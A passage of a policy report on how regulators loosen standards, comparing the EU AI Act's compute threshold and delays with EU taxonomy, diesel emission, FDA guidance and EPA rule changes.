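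The review has moved slowly. The Commission planned to brief governments in September 2025, and its research centre published an outside study, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), to inform its thinking. In February 2026 an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models looked likely to pass the threshold within months. The July amendments didn't change it. The governments' AI Board met again on 18 November, but the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covers industrial AI, vehicle testing and several other subjects, not the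 threshold, which was still 10²⁵ in early December 2026.

This delay has probably increased the number of models covered, because computing gets cheaper and more models pass a fixed threshold each year without anyone voting to tighten it. Doing nothing therefore slowly widens the law's reach, whereas in the pollution and drug examples it keeps the same limit in place.

### What a tenfold rise would exempt

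Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power used to train AI models, lists 33 models that probably used at least 10²⁵ operations. It gives a figure for 25 of them, and 23 of those are below 10²⁶. If the Commission raised the threshold tenfold, the presumption would no longer apply to models such as GPT-4o, Llama 3.1-405B or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It would also no longer apply to the two listed models from the French company Mistral, which used 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

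Of the 33 models, only Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) and Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10²⁶) have estimates above the proposed threshold of 10²⁶. Epoch's range for Claude Opus 4 runs from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, so Grok-3 may be the only one clearly above it. Eight models have no estimate, so the change would exempt between 23 models (70%), if all eight exceed the threshold, and 31 (94%), if none do.

The list ends in mid-2025, and most of these models are no longer near the frontier. Forecasts give a better idea of what the change would mean later. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected between 103 and 306 models to have passed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 to have passed 10²⁶. On those figures, a tenfold rise would exempt slightly more than half of the models, rather than nearly all of them as on the current list. Such forecasts depend on companies continuing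 to use more computing power for training, and DeepSeek's success is a reason to doubt that capable models will always need it.

Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that rises with the largest training run so far, covering every model within a factor of ten of it. This would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which would suit a regulator with a fixed number of staff. But a company could escape its duties because a rival had trained a much larger model.

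An exempted model could still be regulated. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. But the Commission would first have to notice the model, gather evidence and justify its decision, whereas a company whose model is above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and can then argue that the model is an exception. Raising the threshold would therefore shift work from companies, which know how they trained their models, to officials, who may not.

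### A threshold without a floor

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, considering developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. But the Act doesn't specify whether to raise or lower the threshold, or forbid a change that reduces protection.

Better algorithms can justify either lowering or raising the threshold. Suppose they make training three times as efficient each year. A capability that took 10²⁵ operations would take only about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later, so the Commission would have to lower the threshold ninefold to keep covering every model with that capability. But if the largest training runs grew tenfold over the same two years and the Commission wanted to cover only those runs, it would have to raise the threshold tenfold.

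The Act's wording suggests that it is meant to cover the leading models, because the presumption concerns models that match or exceed "the most advanced" ones. A model can therefore leave the top tier without becoming safer. Exempting that model weakens the law only if the law was meant to cover every model able to do a certain amount of damage, rather than whichever models lead the field.

Other powers in the same Act come with a non-regression rule. The first two in the table date from 2024, and the July 2026 amendments did not change their wording.

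| Provision | What the Commission may do | Limit on loosening |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6 | Change the conditions under which a listed use escapes the high-risk category | Needs concrete and reliable evidence; must not decrease the overall level of protection |
| Article 7 | Remove a use from the high-risk list | The use must no longer pose significant risks, and removing it must not decrease overall protection |
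| Article 2(13), added in 2026 | Limit duties for AI in certain regulated products | Product law must protect people at least as well, and overall protection must not fall |
| Article 51(3) | Change the compute threshold | None stated |

Because of the word "overall", the Commission could loosen one condition and argue that another change made up for it, though an opponent could challenge that argument in court. Someone challenging a higher compute threshold would have fewer legal grounds and would probably have to show that the change wasn't "necessary" to reflect the state of the art. Article 51(3) doesn't mention France and Germany's reason, the burden on local firms, so the Commission would need to defend an increase on technical grounds, even if lobbying had prompted it.

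A non-regression rule could still let the European Commission change the compute threshold. The Commission says it could add further thresholds as well as adjust the existing one. For example, it could raise the compute threshold to 10²⁶ and add a capability test that caught the most dangerous smaller models, which might leave nobody less protected. A non-regression rule would require the Commission to show that nobody would be less protected, whereas Article 51(3) lets it raise the threshold without adding anything.

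### The delay that needed a new law

The EU's largest relaxation of the AI Act so far was made through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, rather than this procedure. Companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, were to meet detailed requirements on data, documentation and human oversight from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products. The Act didn't let the Commission postpone those dates alone, so it had to propose the amending law.

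The rules for listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028, 12 months later than planned. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council of the European Union on 29 June. According to the Council, Parliament adopted the text the institutions had already negotiated, with no other amendments. The change came into force six days before the first original deadline.

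With full legislation, inaction blocks a change instead of letting it through. If Parliament or the Council had failed to act on the delay, the old dates would have applied. Supporters of the delay had to win two votes in public. They also had to publish their wording early enough for others to check it. The law firm Osborne Clarke did this check in *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), which marks every proposed addition in green and every deletion in red.

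In the recitals, the introductory part of the law, the lawmakers justify the change by saying that late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance harder than expected. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, supports the point about standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, so companies could hardly show that they met the rest. But the same delays also make it harder to trust the new dates. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the law from the opposite position, arguing that the high-risk rules demand too much and that the EU has merely given itself more time.

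According to the recitals, the changes are also meant to ease compliance without reducing protection, but the delay itself seems to reduce it. People will go 16 months longer without the safeguards, and some of the loss could be permanent because a high-risk system that reaches the market before the rules start stays outside them unless its design later changes significantly. A hiring tool released in October 2026 would have been covered under the old dates, but its maker can now keep selling it unchanged after December 2027 without meeting the requirements. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 regardless.

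In the same package, the lawmakers loosened the rules for machinery by moving it to a list of products to which most of the Act doesn't directly apply. They also tightened other rules by banning AI systems made to produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The delay was an open weakening because the text gave its dates and reasons, though the recitals describe it too favourably. No non-regression rule could have stopped it, because the clauses in Articles 6 and 7 bind only the Commission, and Parliament and the Council can change the Act that contains them.

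### Gas and nuclear power as sustainable investments

The procedure for delegated acts has had a harder test outside AI, in the EU taxonomy, a list of economic activities that companies and investment funds may count as environmentally sustainable. Parliament and the Council set general criteria in a 2020 law and left the details to the Commission. The law also created an expert group, the Platform on Sustainable Finance, to advise on those details.

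On 31 December 2021 the Commission sent the Platform a draft that added certain gas and nuclear power plants to the taxonomy, and gave it until 21 January to respond. The Platform's experts advised against the draft. They thought the gas criteria were far too loose. The taxonomy's usual limit for electricity was 100 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, counted over the whole life cycle, including leaks from pipelines. The draft allowed new gas plants 270 grams, counted only at the plant. The experts also thought the nuclear criteria didn't ensure that plants would avoid significant harm to the environment.

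A gas plant could also qualify if its yearly emissions, averaged over 20 years, stayed within 550 kilograms per kilowatt of capacity. A plant that emits 350 grams per kilowatt-hour fails the 270-gram test, but it would qualify under the yearly limit if it ran at full power for no more than about 1,570 hours a year on average (550 kilograms divided by 350 grams), or 18% of the year. The Commission argued that such plants would replace coal and back up wind and solar power. The experts replied that an activity can be useful during a transition without being green.

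The Commission adopted the act in March 2022 without the usual public feedback period. It had loosened the draft's requirements for gas plants, which still had to switch fully to renewable or low-carbon gas by the end of 2035 but no longer had to reach 30% by 2026 and 55% by 2030. It also added a rule requiring companies to report their gas and nuclear activities separately, so that investors who disagree with the label can avoid them.

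Two parliamentary committees backed an objection in June by 76 votes to 62. In the full Parliament on 6 July, 278 members voted for the objection, 328 voted against and 33 abstained. It needed 353 votes, so it would have failed even if every abstainer had supported it. The Council didn't block the act either, and the new criteria applied from January 2023.

Austria, which opposes nuclear power, sued the Commission in October 2022 with Luxembourg's support. It argued, among other things, that the Commission had exceeded its powers, skipped public consultation and an impact assessment, and ignored the risks of nuclear accidents and waste. On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court dismissed the case in full. It held that the Commission was entitled to treat nuclear power as having near-zero greenhouse gas emissions, and to accept gas as part of a gradual reduction in emissions. Austria could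 appeal to the Court of Justice, the higher of the two EU courts, only on points of law. René Repasi, a German member of the European Parliament, had also sued, arguing that such an important choice belonged to the legislature. The General Court rejected his case in 2023 without examining that argument, because an individual member had no standing.

This change was not quiet, since the experts criticised it publicly, Parliament debated it for months and the court examined it in detail. But none of them had altered the criteria by the time of the judgment. The experts could only advise, the opponents in Parliament were 75 votes short, and the judges gave the Commission wide discretion over technical and scientific questions. The separate reporting rule is the most useful remaining protection because it lets investors apply a stricter standard than the EU's.

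### How 80 milligrams became 168

A dispute over diesel cars began under an older committee procedure. An EU regulation of 2007 limited emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, to 80 milligrams per kilometre for new diesel cars under the Euro 6 standard. Cars that met the limit in the laboratory emitted several times as much on the road. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted using software that recognised the laboratory test. At the time, the EU was preparing to add a test in real traffic with portable equipment.

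Testers multiplied the limit by a "conformity factor" before deciding whether a car had passed the test. In October 2015 a committee of national officials agreed on looser factors than the Commission had first proposed. The table gives the dates for new types of car. Other new cars had at least another year.

| New types from | Factor | Permitted on the road |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
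| January 2020, as first planned | 1.5 | 120 mg/km |
| January 2020, after a 2018 revision | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 mg/km |

Part of the allowance was reasonable, because portable equipment is less accurate than laboratory equipment. The rules put that uncertainty at 50% of the limit, which accounts for the factor of 1.5. The first factor allowed a further 48 milligrams, which measurement error can't explain, to give manufacturers time to adapt their cars.

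The first factor more than doubled the 80 milligrams of pollution permitted by the law, but it still allowed less than cars had been emitting on the road when there was no road test. Because the regulation required cars to comply in normal use, the 80 milligram limit is the better baseline in law, even if the looser test made the air cleaner than it had been.

Under the older procedure, Parliament could object only on limited grounds, such as that the Commission had exceeded its powers, and only by a majority of all its members. On 3 February 2016, 317 members voted for a veto, 323 voted against, and 61 abstained. The veto needed 376 votes, so a few switched votes would not have changed the result.

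Paris, Brussels and Madrid then went to court. In December 2018 the General Court ruled in their favour, holding that the Commission could not use a conformity factor to change a limit that Parliament and the Council had set. It annulled the factors but let them stay in force for up to a year to avoid disrupting the car market. In response, the Commission proposed in 2019 that Parliament and the Council write the factors into the law themselves, as the court had said was necessary.

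Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed, which suspended the annulment under the EU courts' rules. In January 2022 the Court of Justice overturned the judgment because the cities had no right to sue. The General Court had thought that the factors restricted the cities' power to keep polluting cars off their streets. The Court of Justice found that the factors didn't restrict that power and so didn't concern the cities directly. It never decided whether the Commission had been allowed to set the factors.

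The cities had won on the substance, but they lost because they did not have standing, and the factors applied throughout. A member state could have made the same argument without having to prove direct concern, but none sued. The Commission and the national officials later reduced the factors as portable equipment improved and manufacturers adapted. Part of the relaxation was therefore temporary, though cars sold under the factor of 2.1 stay on the road for many years.

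The Commission could change the AI threshold in the same way, by keeping the number and changing how computing power is counted. The industry paper that asked for 10²⁶ also asked the Commission to stop requiring companies to track the computing power they use to generate synthetic training data. Suppose a company spends 9 × 10²⁴ operations on training and 3 × 10²⁴ on generating the data. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, enough for the law to presume systemic risk, but the model falls below the threshold if the synthetic data isn't counted. The paper argued that much of this data never reaches the final training run and that companies can't separate out the part that does. That may be true, but the Commission sets out how to count in guidelines, which neither Parliament nor the Council can formally veto.

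Companies also report their own totals for computing power. Uuk describes an open letter from several organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urging the EU to build the capacity to verify those reports. Until it can, a company could stay below the threshold by undercounting, and because no rule would have changed, no objection period or court case would begin.

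## What protects FDA standards that are set in guidance?

The FDA sets many of its standards in guidance, which no legislature votes on, much like the Commission's guidelines on counting computing power. American law requires "substantial evidence" that a new drug works, but Congress left the agency to work out what that means for a cancer pill or a vaccine. The FDA could put the details into binding regulations, but that can take years, and testing methods keep changing. Guidance is quicker to write and correct, and a company with a better method can use that method instead, as long as the result satisfies the law.

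Companies usually follow FDA guidance even though it isn't binding, because the FDA also decides whether they can sell their products. A number in guidance can therefore work much like a legal limit, but the FDA can lower it in fewer steps.

### Drafts, comments and an exception

Those steps are in a regulation, 21 CFR 10.115, which does bind the agency. The FDA created it in *Administrative Practices and Procedures; Good Guidance Practices* (2000) to comply with a 1997 law. The regulation (FDA, *Good guidance practices*, 2019) divides guidance into two levels and lets some Level 1 documents skip the draft stage.

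| | Level 1, usual route | Level 1, exception | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | First interpretations of a law, changes that are more than minor, complex science, highly controversial issues | The same | Existing practice and minor changes |
| Notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal | For the draft and the final version | On publication | Not required |
| When the FDA invites comments | Before it writes the final version | On publication | On publication |
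| When the document takes effect | After the FDA has reviewed the comments | At once | At once, unless the FDA states otherwise |

The FDA can issue guidance without seeking comment first if it determines that prior comment is "not feasible or appropriate". The regulation doesn't define those words or require the agency to publish its reasons. The FDA must review the comments it receives but doesn't have to answer them. When it revises a document, it must name the version it is replacing, but it doesn't have to list the changes.

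The regulation also forbids the FDA to use speeches, interviews or journal articles to first announce new expectations to a broad audience. Anyone who thinks an employee has broken these rules can complain to that employee's supervisor, then to the next supervisor up, and eventually to an ombudsman, though this process doesn't help much if the commissioner broke the rules.

Courts offer limited protection. A judge can normally review only a final decision that has legal consequences, and nonbinding guidance usually doesn't have any. If the FDA treats its guidance as binding, a judge can strike it down for skipping the procedure required for binding rules. Judges can also review the approval of a particular product, but only if someone with standing sues. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a challenge to the FDA's looser conditions for the abortion drug mifepristone because the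 doctors and groups who sued could not show that the change had injured them.

Challenging a decision not to enforce a rule is harder still. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case about the FDA, the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review such decisions, but there are exceptions. In 2017 the FDA used guidance to let makers of e-cigarettes already on sale wait until August 2022 to apply for a review that Congress had required. Paediatricians and health groups sued, and in 2019 a federal judge in Maryland struck the guidance down and set an earlier deadline. They won because the FDA had suspended a duty written into a statute. Their case would have been much weaker if the FDA had relaxed a standard that existed only in its own guidance.

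### Two months of follow-up

In the summer of 2020 several companies began large trials of COVID-19 vaccines, and President Trump hoped to have a vaccine by the election on 3 November. On 8 September the chief executives of nine competing companies, including Pfizer, Moderna and Johnson & Johnson, signed a public pledge to seek approval or emergency authorisation only after a large trial, designed to meet the requirements of expert regulators such as the FDA, had shown their vaccine was safe and effective.

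The FDA was drafting guidance on emergency authorisation for COVID-19 vaccines. Its most important criterion, according to Fierce Pharma's *After White House seeks to block tougher COVID-19 vaccine guidelines*, was "a median follow-up duration of at least two months" after the last dose, which meant that at least half of the participants had to be two months or more past their final injection. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine centre, explained in The Pantagraph's *White House blocks FDA guidelines* that the most serious side effects of vaccines often occur in the first several weeks.

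The criterion effectively ruled out an authorisation before the election on 3 November. Pfizer's large trial opened on 27 July, and participants received two doses three weeks apart. To have two months of data by election day, half the participants would have needed their second dose by 3 September and their first by 13 August, 17 days after the trial opened.

The White House reviewed the draft and didn't release it. On 5 October 2020, newspapers reported that White House officials had blocked it. *White House nixes tougher FDA guidelines on vaccine approval* (Associated Press, 2020) quotes an unnamed senior official as saying that the White House wanted a safe vaccine without "additional loopholes" that would slow the process. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, which had a Democratic majority, concluded in 2022 that the aim was to make an authorisation possible before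 the election.

On Tuesday morning the FDA published the criteria itself, in an appendix to the briefing papers for its vaccine advisory committee, a panel of independent experts due to meet in public on 22 October. RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance* (2020) describes the appendix as five pages of advice the agency had already given to manufacturers. The White House approved the formal guidance shortly afterwards, according to The Washington Post's *White House clears Food and Drug Administration coronavirus vaccine standards*. That night Trump called the new rules "just another political hit job" in a tweet that Roll Call quoted.

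The two-month follow-up standard stayed in place. Pfizer announced its first results on 9 November, applied on 20 November once it had the safety data, and received authorisation on 11 December.

### Who saved the vaccine criteria?

The FDA's staff did the most to protect the criteria, by publishing them when the White House would not. The advisory committee made this possible, because the agency routinely published papers before committee meetings and didn't need White House approval to do so. WHYY's *FDA discloses vaccine guidelines blocked by White House* points out that such papers lack the weight of formal guidance. That mattered little once everyone could read the criteria, and The New York Times (2020) judged that publication had effectively made them official.

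The committee's members hadn't discussed anything by that Tuesday, so their opinions mattered only later. Citeline's *COVID-19 Vaccines* (2020) reports that at the meeting on 22 October some of them thought two months might be too short. That would have made it awkward for anyone to argue for a shorter period. Marks had also promised an open committee meeting before every vaccine authorisation, so experts would have been watching any decision to accept weaker data.

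The companies' pledge didn't mention two months of follow-up. It committed them to whatever regulators required, so a company could have kept its word with a shorter follow-up if the FDA had accepted one. But each company did learn from it that its rivals were not planning to apply without a large trial. Some companies went further once the dispute began. According to The New York Times' *White House Blocks New Coronavirus Vaccine Guidelines*, Johnson & Johnson and others said they would follow the FDA's advice whatever the White House did, and a lower standard is of little use to a government if no company will apply under it.

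Alex Azar, the health secretary, said at the time that the FDA had already told the manufacturers what it would look for. If so, the block kept the criteria from the public more than from the companies. It would still have made the criteria easier to abandon quietly, because outsiders can't object if a criterion they have never seen is waived.

None of this was legally decisive, because the law gives the health secretary the power to authorise products in an emergency. The secretary normally leaves this to the FDA but could have overruled the agency. Stephen Hahn, the commissioner at the time, told the House subcommittee that he had "totally supported the science" behind the guidance, according to Stars and Stripes (2022). A commissioner who gave in to pressure more easily might never have allowed the appendix to be released.

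The criterion also had a drawback, because delaying a vaccine could lead to more deaths, and by mid-November more than 1,000 Americans a day were dying of COVID-19. Pfizer had no efficacy result before 9 November, so waiting for the follow-up data probably delayed its application by less than two weeks.

### Aducanumab

An advisory committee had much less influence over the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. Its developer, Biogen, stopped two identical trials in March 2019 because an early analysis predicted that both would fail. With more complete data, only one trial showed slightly slower decline at the high dose. On 6 November 2020 the FDA asked its committee of outside neurologists and statisticians whether that trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

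On 7 June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab by a different route, called accelerated approval. The agency can approve a drug for a serious disease this way based on the drug's effect on a surrogate, a laboratory measure that the agency considers reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Aducanumab clearly removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The FDA had told the committee in November that it was not using amyloid as a surrogate, so the members never voted on the argument that the FDA later used to approve the drug.

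The agency chose a different standard without changing any published one, much as OpenAI and Google reinterpreted their frameworks without editing them. The FDA defended its choice by arguing that patients with a fatal disease and few treatments may reasonably accept more uncertainty. Later evidence gives this some support, since two other drugs that remove amyloid modestly slowed decline in large trials, but nobody had that evidence in June 2021.

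Three committee members resigned within days. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, called it probably the worst drug approval in recent American history. In July the FDA narrowed the drug's label from everyone with Alzheimer's to people in the early stages. That month its acting commissioner also asked the health department's inspector general to investigate the agency's dealings with Biogen. Two House committees reported in December 2022 that the process had been "rife with irregularities". They found that the FDA had assessed the drug under the usual standard for nine months, then considered it for accelerated approval for three weeks. In January 2025 the inspector general raised concerns about three of the 24 accelerated approvals it had examined, including this one.

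This scrutiny exposed the decision but didn't reverse it. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, did more to limit the drug's use. In April 2022 it decided to cover drugs of this type that had only accelerated approval just for patients in clinical trials. Few people could pay for the drug themselves, at a launch price of $56,000 a year, and Biogen gave it up in 2024. Medicare could refuse broader coverage despite the FDA's approval because the law gives it its own test for what to pay for.

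The FDA had given Biogen until 2030 to report on a further trial to confirm that aducanumab helped patients. In December 2022, Congress changed the law so that the FDA can require such a trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and can withdraw a drug faster if the trial fails. Companies must also report on the trial's progress every six months. But the FDA can still switch to accelerated approval after its advisory committee votes against a drug, and it doesn't have to consult the committee again about the surrogate endpoint.

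### How often the FDA overrules its committees

Aducanumab was an unusual case. In *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) compared committee votes on medical products from 2008 to 2015 with what the FDA then did. The FDA disagreed with 22% of the recommendations, and in about three-quarters of those disagreements it was stricter than the committee.

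In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) found a different pattern across 409 advisory committee meetings about human drugs between 2010 and 2021. The FDA acted in line with 88% of votes on regulatory questions. It approved 97% of the new drugs that committees supported and 33% of those they opposed.

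The two studies covered different products and decisions. Timing probably explains part of the gap too, because Daval and colleagues followed drugs until late 2022. If the FDA first rejected a drug, in line with the vote, and approved it years later on new data, the approval would count as a departure from the committee's advice. Some of that 33% may therefore be drugs whose makers did the further research the committee wanted. Kesselheim, who resigned over aducanumab, co-wrote the study, but anyone can check its counts against public records.

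Neither study can show how much influence the committees have, because the FDA chooses which products to send them and what to ask. It has been sending them fewer products. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings about drugs in 2012 and 18 in 2021, and the share of newly approved drugs that a committee had reviewed fell from 55% in 2010 to 6% in 2021. Since 2007 the law has required the FDA either to refer a completely new drug to a committee or to summarise in its approval letter why it didn't. The FDA can meet this requirement by writing one sentence saying that the application raised no significant issues, so the requirement has not prevented the decline in meetings. In 2025 the head of the FDA's drug centre, George Tidmarsh, said that he wanted to move away from meetings about individual drugs.

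If the FDA had not held a meeting on vaccines in October 2020, it would have had no briefing papers in which to publish its criteria.

### Software and wristbands in January 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced two guidance documents without first publishing a draft or asking for comments. One covers clinical decision support software, which helps doctors and nurses diagnose and treat patients. The other covers low-risk wellness products such as fitness trackers. The FDA had published drafts of the previous software guidance in 2017 and 2019 before finalizing it in 2022, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026).

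Under the 2022 version of the guidance, software that gave a doctor a single answer instead of a list of options was a medical device and came under FDA oversight. One concern was that busy doctors might simply accept the answer. The FDA still reads the law this way, but in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) it says it won't enforce the requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate. For example, it won't enforce them for software that uses a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test to predict future heart problems. Software that predicts a problem in the next 24 hours still comes under FDA oversight. Gonzalez and Newberger note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the agency doesn't say where the exemption ends between those two cases.

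The wellness revision reversed a recent decision. In July 2025 the FDA warned the company WHOOP that its wristband's blood pressure feature was a medical device, because blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing disease. Six months later the agency listed a very similar wristband as an example of a wellness product that needs no review. To qualify, the maker must not market it for medical use and must have validated its readings, though the maker's own tests can count as validation.

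Martin Makary, then the FDA commissioner, gave his reasons in a video and in a speech at a consumer electronics show. He wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation" and attract investment, and said that the 2022 rules had forced developers to "build dumber software". The first two reasons concern drawbacks of the limit that the FDA already knew about. The third concerns how the 2022 rules worked in practice, and could have justified a revision if he had backed it with evidence.

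Critics of the old rules had other good arguments. Industry had long complained that the 2022 version was stricter than the statute it interpreted. Gonzalez and Newberger describe small companies that asked the FDA about features similar to those of large technology companies and were told that theirs were medical devices. The two lawyers welcome much of the change, but ask whether the agency put innovation ahead of patient safety. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulatory shift, because many existing policies remain.

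Whether the FDA followed its own procedure also depends on the size of the change. A minor change would be Level 2, but a larger one would be Level 1 and need prior public comment unless the FDA invoked the exception. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) argues that the size of the changes and Makary's statements point to Level 1, and finds no sign that the agency invoked the exception. Makary promised hundreds of millions of dollars of new investment, which would make it hard for him to call the revision minor. An opponent could challenge the lack of prior comment in court, but would have to overcome the rule that judges rarely review a decision not to enforce.

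The FDA weakened the standard openly, though by a questionable route, since it disclosed the direction of the change and a reason for it. It was less open about the details. It deleted a statement that software giving a patient a risk score counts as a device, and readers relied on law firms to compare the versions. On 29 January it replaced the software guidance again, with a notice at the front that identifies the 6 January version but doesn't list the changes. Anyone can still comment "at any time" on the FDA's page for the document.

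### From two trials to one

The other big change of 2026 concerns how much evidence a new drug needs. For decades the FDA generally asked for two adequate and well-controlled trials. Since 1997 the law has also allowed one such trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as data from related drugs or research on how the drug works in the body.

Makary first described the plan to make one trial the default in an interview with STAT News, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. He and Vinay Prasad, who ran the FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological products, then announced it in a medical journal on 18 February, in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026). The agency's regulation does not allow it to announce new expectations in interviews or journal articles. In the article, the two officials reject a possible defence, that nothing was new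 because one trial had been legal for almost 30 years. They deny that the change is modest and argue that defaults strongly influence what people and institutions do.

They argue that biologists now understand much better how drugs work, so a second trial is only one of several ways to check a result. They also note that a single large trial can cost $30 million to $150 million and take years. In their view, two badly designed trials prove less than one good one, and reviewers could examine a single trial more closely.

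If trials are independent, a drug that does nothing has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial and about a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two, since 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625. The risk to patients depends on how many of the drugs in trials work. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 do, and that each trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. After one trial, 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones pass, so a fifth of the successes are false. After two trials, 81 working drugs and fewer than one useless one pass. If half of the drugs work, fewer than 3% of the successes after one trial are false.

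The confirmatory evidence therefore has to screen out most of those 22. It may well do so for a drug with a well-understood mechanism, and Prasad and Makary accept that drugs with vague mechanisms may still need two trials. The two-trial figures also make the old rule look more reliable than it was, because two trials with the same design flaw are not independent and can both be wrong.

The FDA was already approving many drugs on the basis of one trial. BioPharma Dive (2026) reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines approved in 2020 had only one pivotal trial, and Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that approvals had most often relied on a single study since 2017. The change in the formal default therefore followed existing practice, but a default still matters to a company deciding whether to plan a second trial.

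Former officials objected more to the process than to the idea. In *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former commissioner Robert Califf calls the other factors in the article reasonable but thinks it was too short to set out a policy. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, asks whether the two officials consulted anyone. Richard Pazdur, who briefly led the drug centre, named the shift and the way the agency announced it among his reasons for leaving.

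The draft guidance followed in June, four months after the article, with 90 days for comments. Makary had left the agency in May, so the policy outlasted him. The Federal Register notice for FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) gives advances in biology and better data as the agency's reasons. It lists three changes from the 2019 draft, while an outsider's redline of the two drafts marks 370 changes to the content. The notice says that the new text "clarifies" how companies can rely on one trial, but does not state that the default has moved from two trials to one. Someone who had missed the journal article could have read the notice without learning which way the standard was moving. Lawyers did recognize the shift, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*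 (2026) suggests that the FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial.

The draft makes one rule stricter. In 2019 the FDA discussed treating a single large trial as the equivalent of two. The draft removes that discussion because the law requires confirmatory evidence whenever a company relies on one trial. Only Congress can change that requirement, so companies still need at least one sound trial and confirmatory evidence. The statute doesn't specify how strong that evidence must be, so the FDA will decide that in guidance and case by case.

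### Changes agreed in advance

For some medical devices, Congress has given the FDA a way to settle the terms of future revisions in advance. The December 2022 law that tightened accelerated approval also authorised predetermined change control plans. A device maker normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a significant change to its product, which is slow for software that improves whenever its developers retrain it on new data. With a plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, and the FDA reviews them together with the original device. The maker can then make those changes without another review.

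In guidance for devices that use AI, the FDA recommends that a maker's plan for modifying a device have three parts: a list of the specific modifications, a description of how the maker will develop and test each one, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The description should include the results that a new version must achieve.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans. Its plan might let it retrain the software on scans from new hospitals if the new version detects at least 92% of strokes in a test set and raises false alarms for at most 8% of healthy patients. If a new version detects only 91%, the company can't release it under the plan, even if a rival has just launched something faster. It also can't use the plan to add a feature that looks for tumours, however well it performs. To lower the 92% figure, the company would normally have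 to go back to the FDA.

Unlike an AI company with its safety framework, the device maker can't rewrite the plan alone. The maker and the regulator agree on the test before either knows which future version will have trouble passing it.

Many new devices reach the market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an older device. If the older device has a change control plan, Congress also requires the comparison to use the version the FDA reviewed, not one the maker has since altered. This prevents a series of changes that no official examined from becoming the standard for the next product.

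Plans work best when the maker can foresee the change and measure the result. They don't help much with a hazard that nobody thought to test for. A figure such as 92% also means less if the test scans no longer resemble the patients. The maker runs the tests itself, usually without the FDA checking the results before the new version's release.

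## When have courts stopped emissions standards from being relaxed?

The FDA can usually relax its guidance without answering comments or defending the change in court. The EPA has less freedom with emissions standards because they are binding rules, and people harmed by a change can ask a court to strike it down. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires notice and comment, which means the agency must publish a draft, answer significant comments and give its reasons. For most air pollution rules, the Clean Air Act also requires the EPA to put the supporting data in a public docket and forbids it to rely on any other data. Opponents have 60 days after the final rule is published to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

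An agency must go through the same steps to delay or repeal a rule as to issue one. It can skip public comment for "good cause", but judges mostly limit this exception to emergencies. Judges also consider only the reasons the agency published at the time, so government lawyers can't supply a better one later. An agency that hides its reasons for weakening a standard may therefore be unable to defend the change in court.

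### Two Supreme Court cases on changing course

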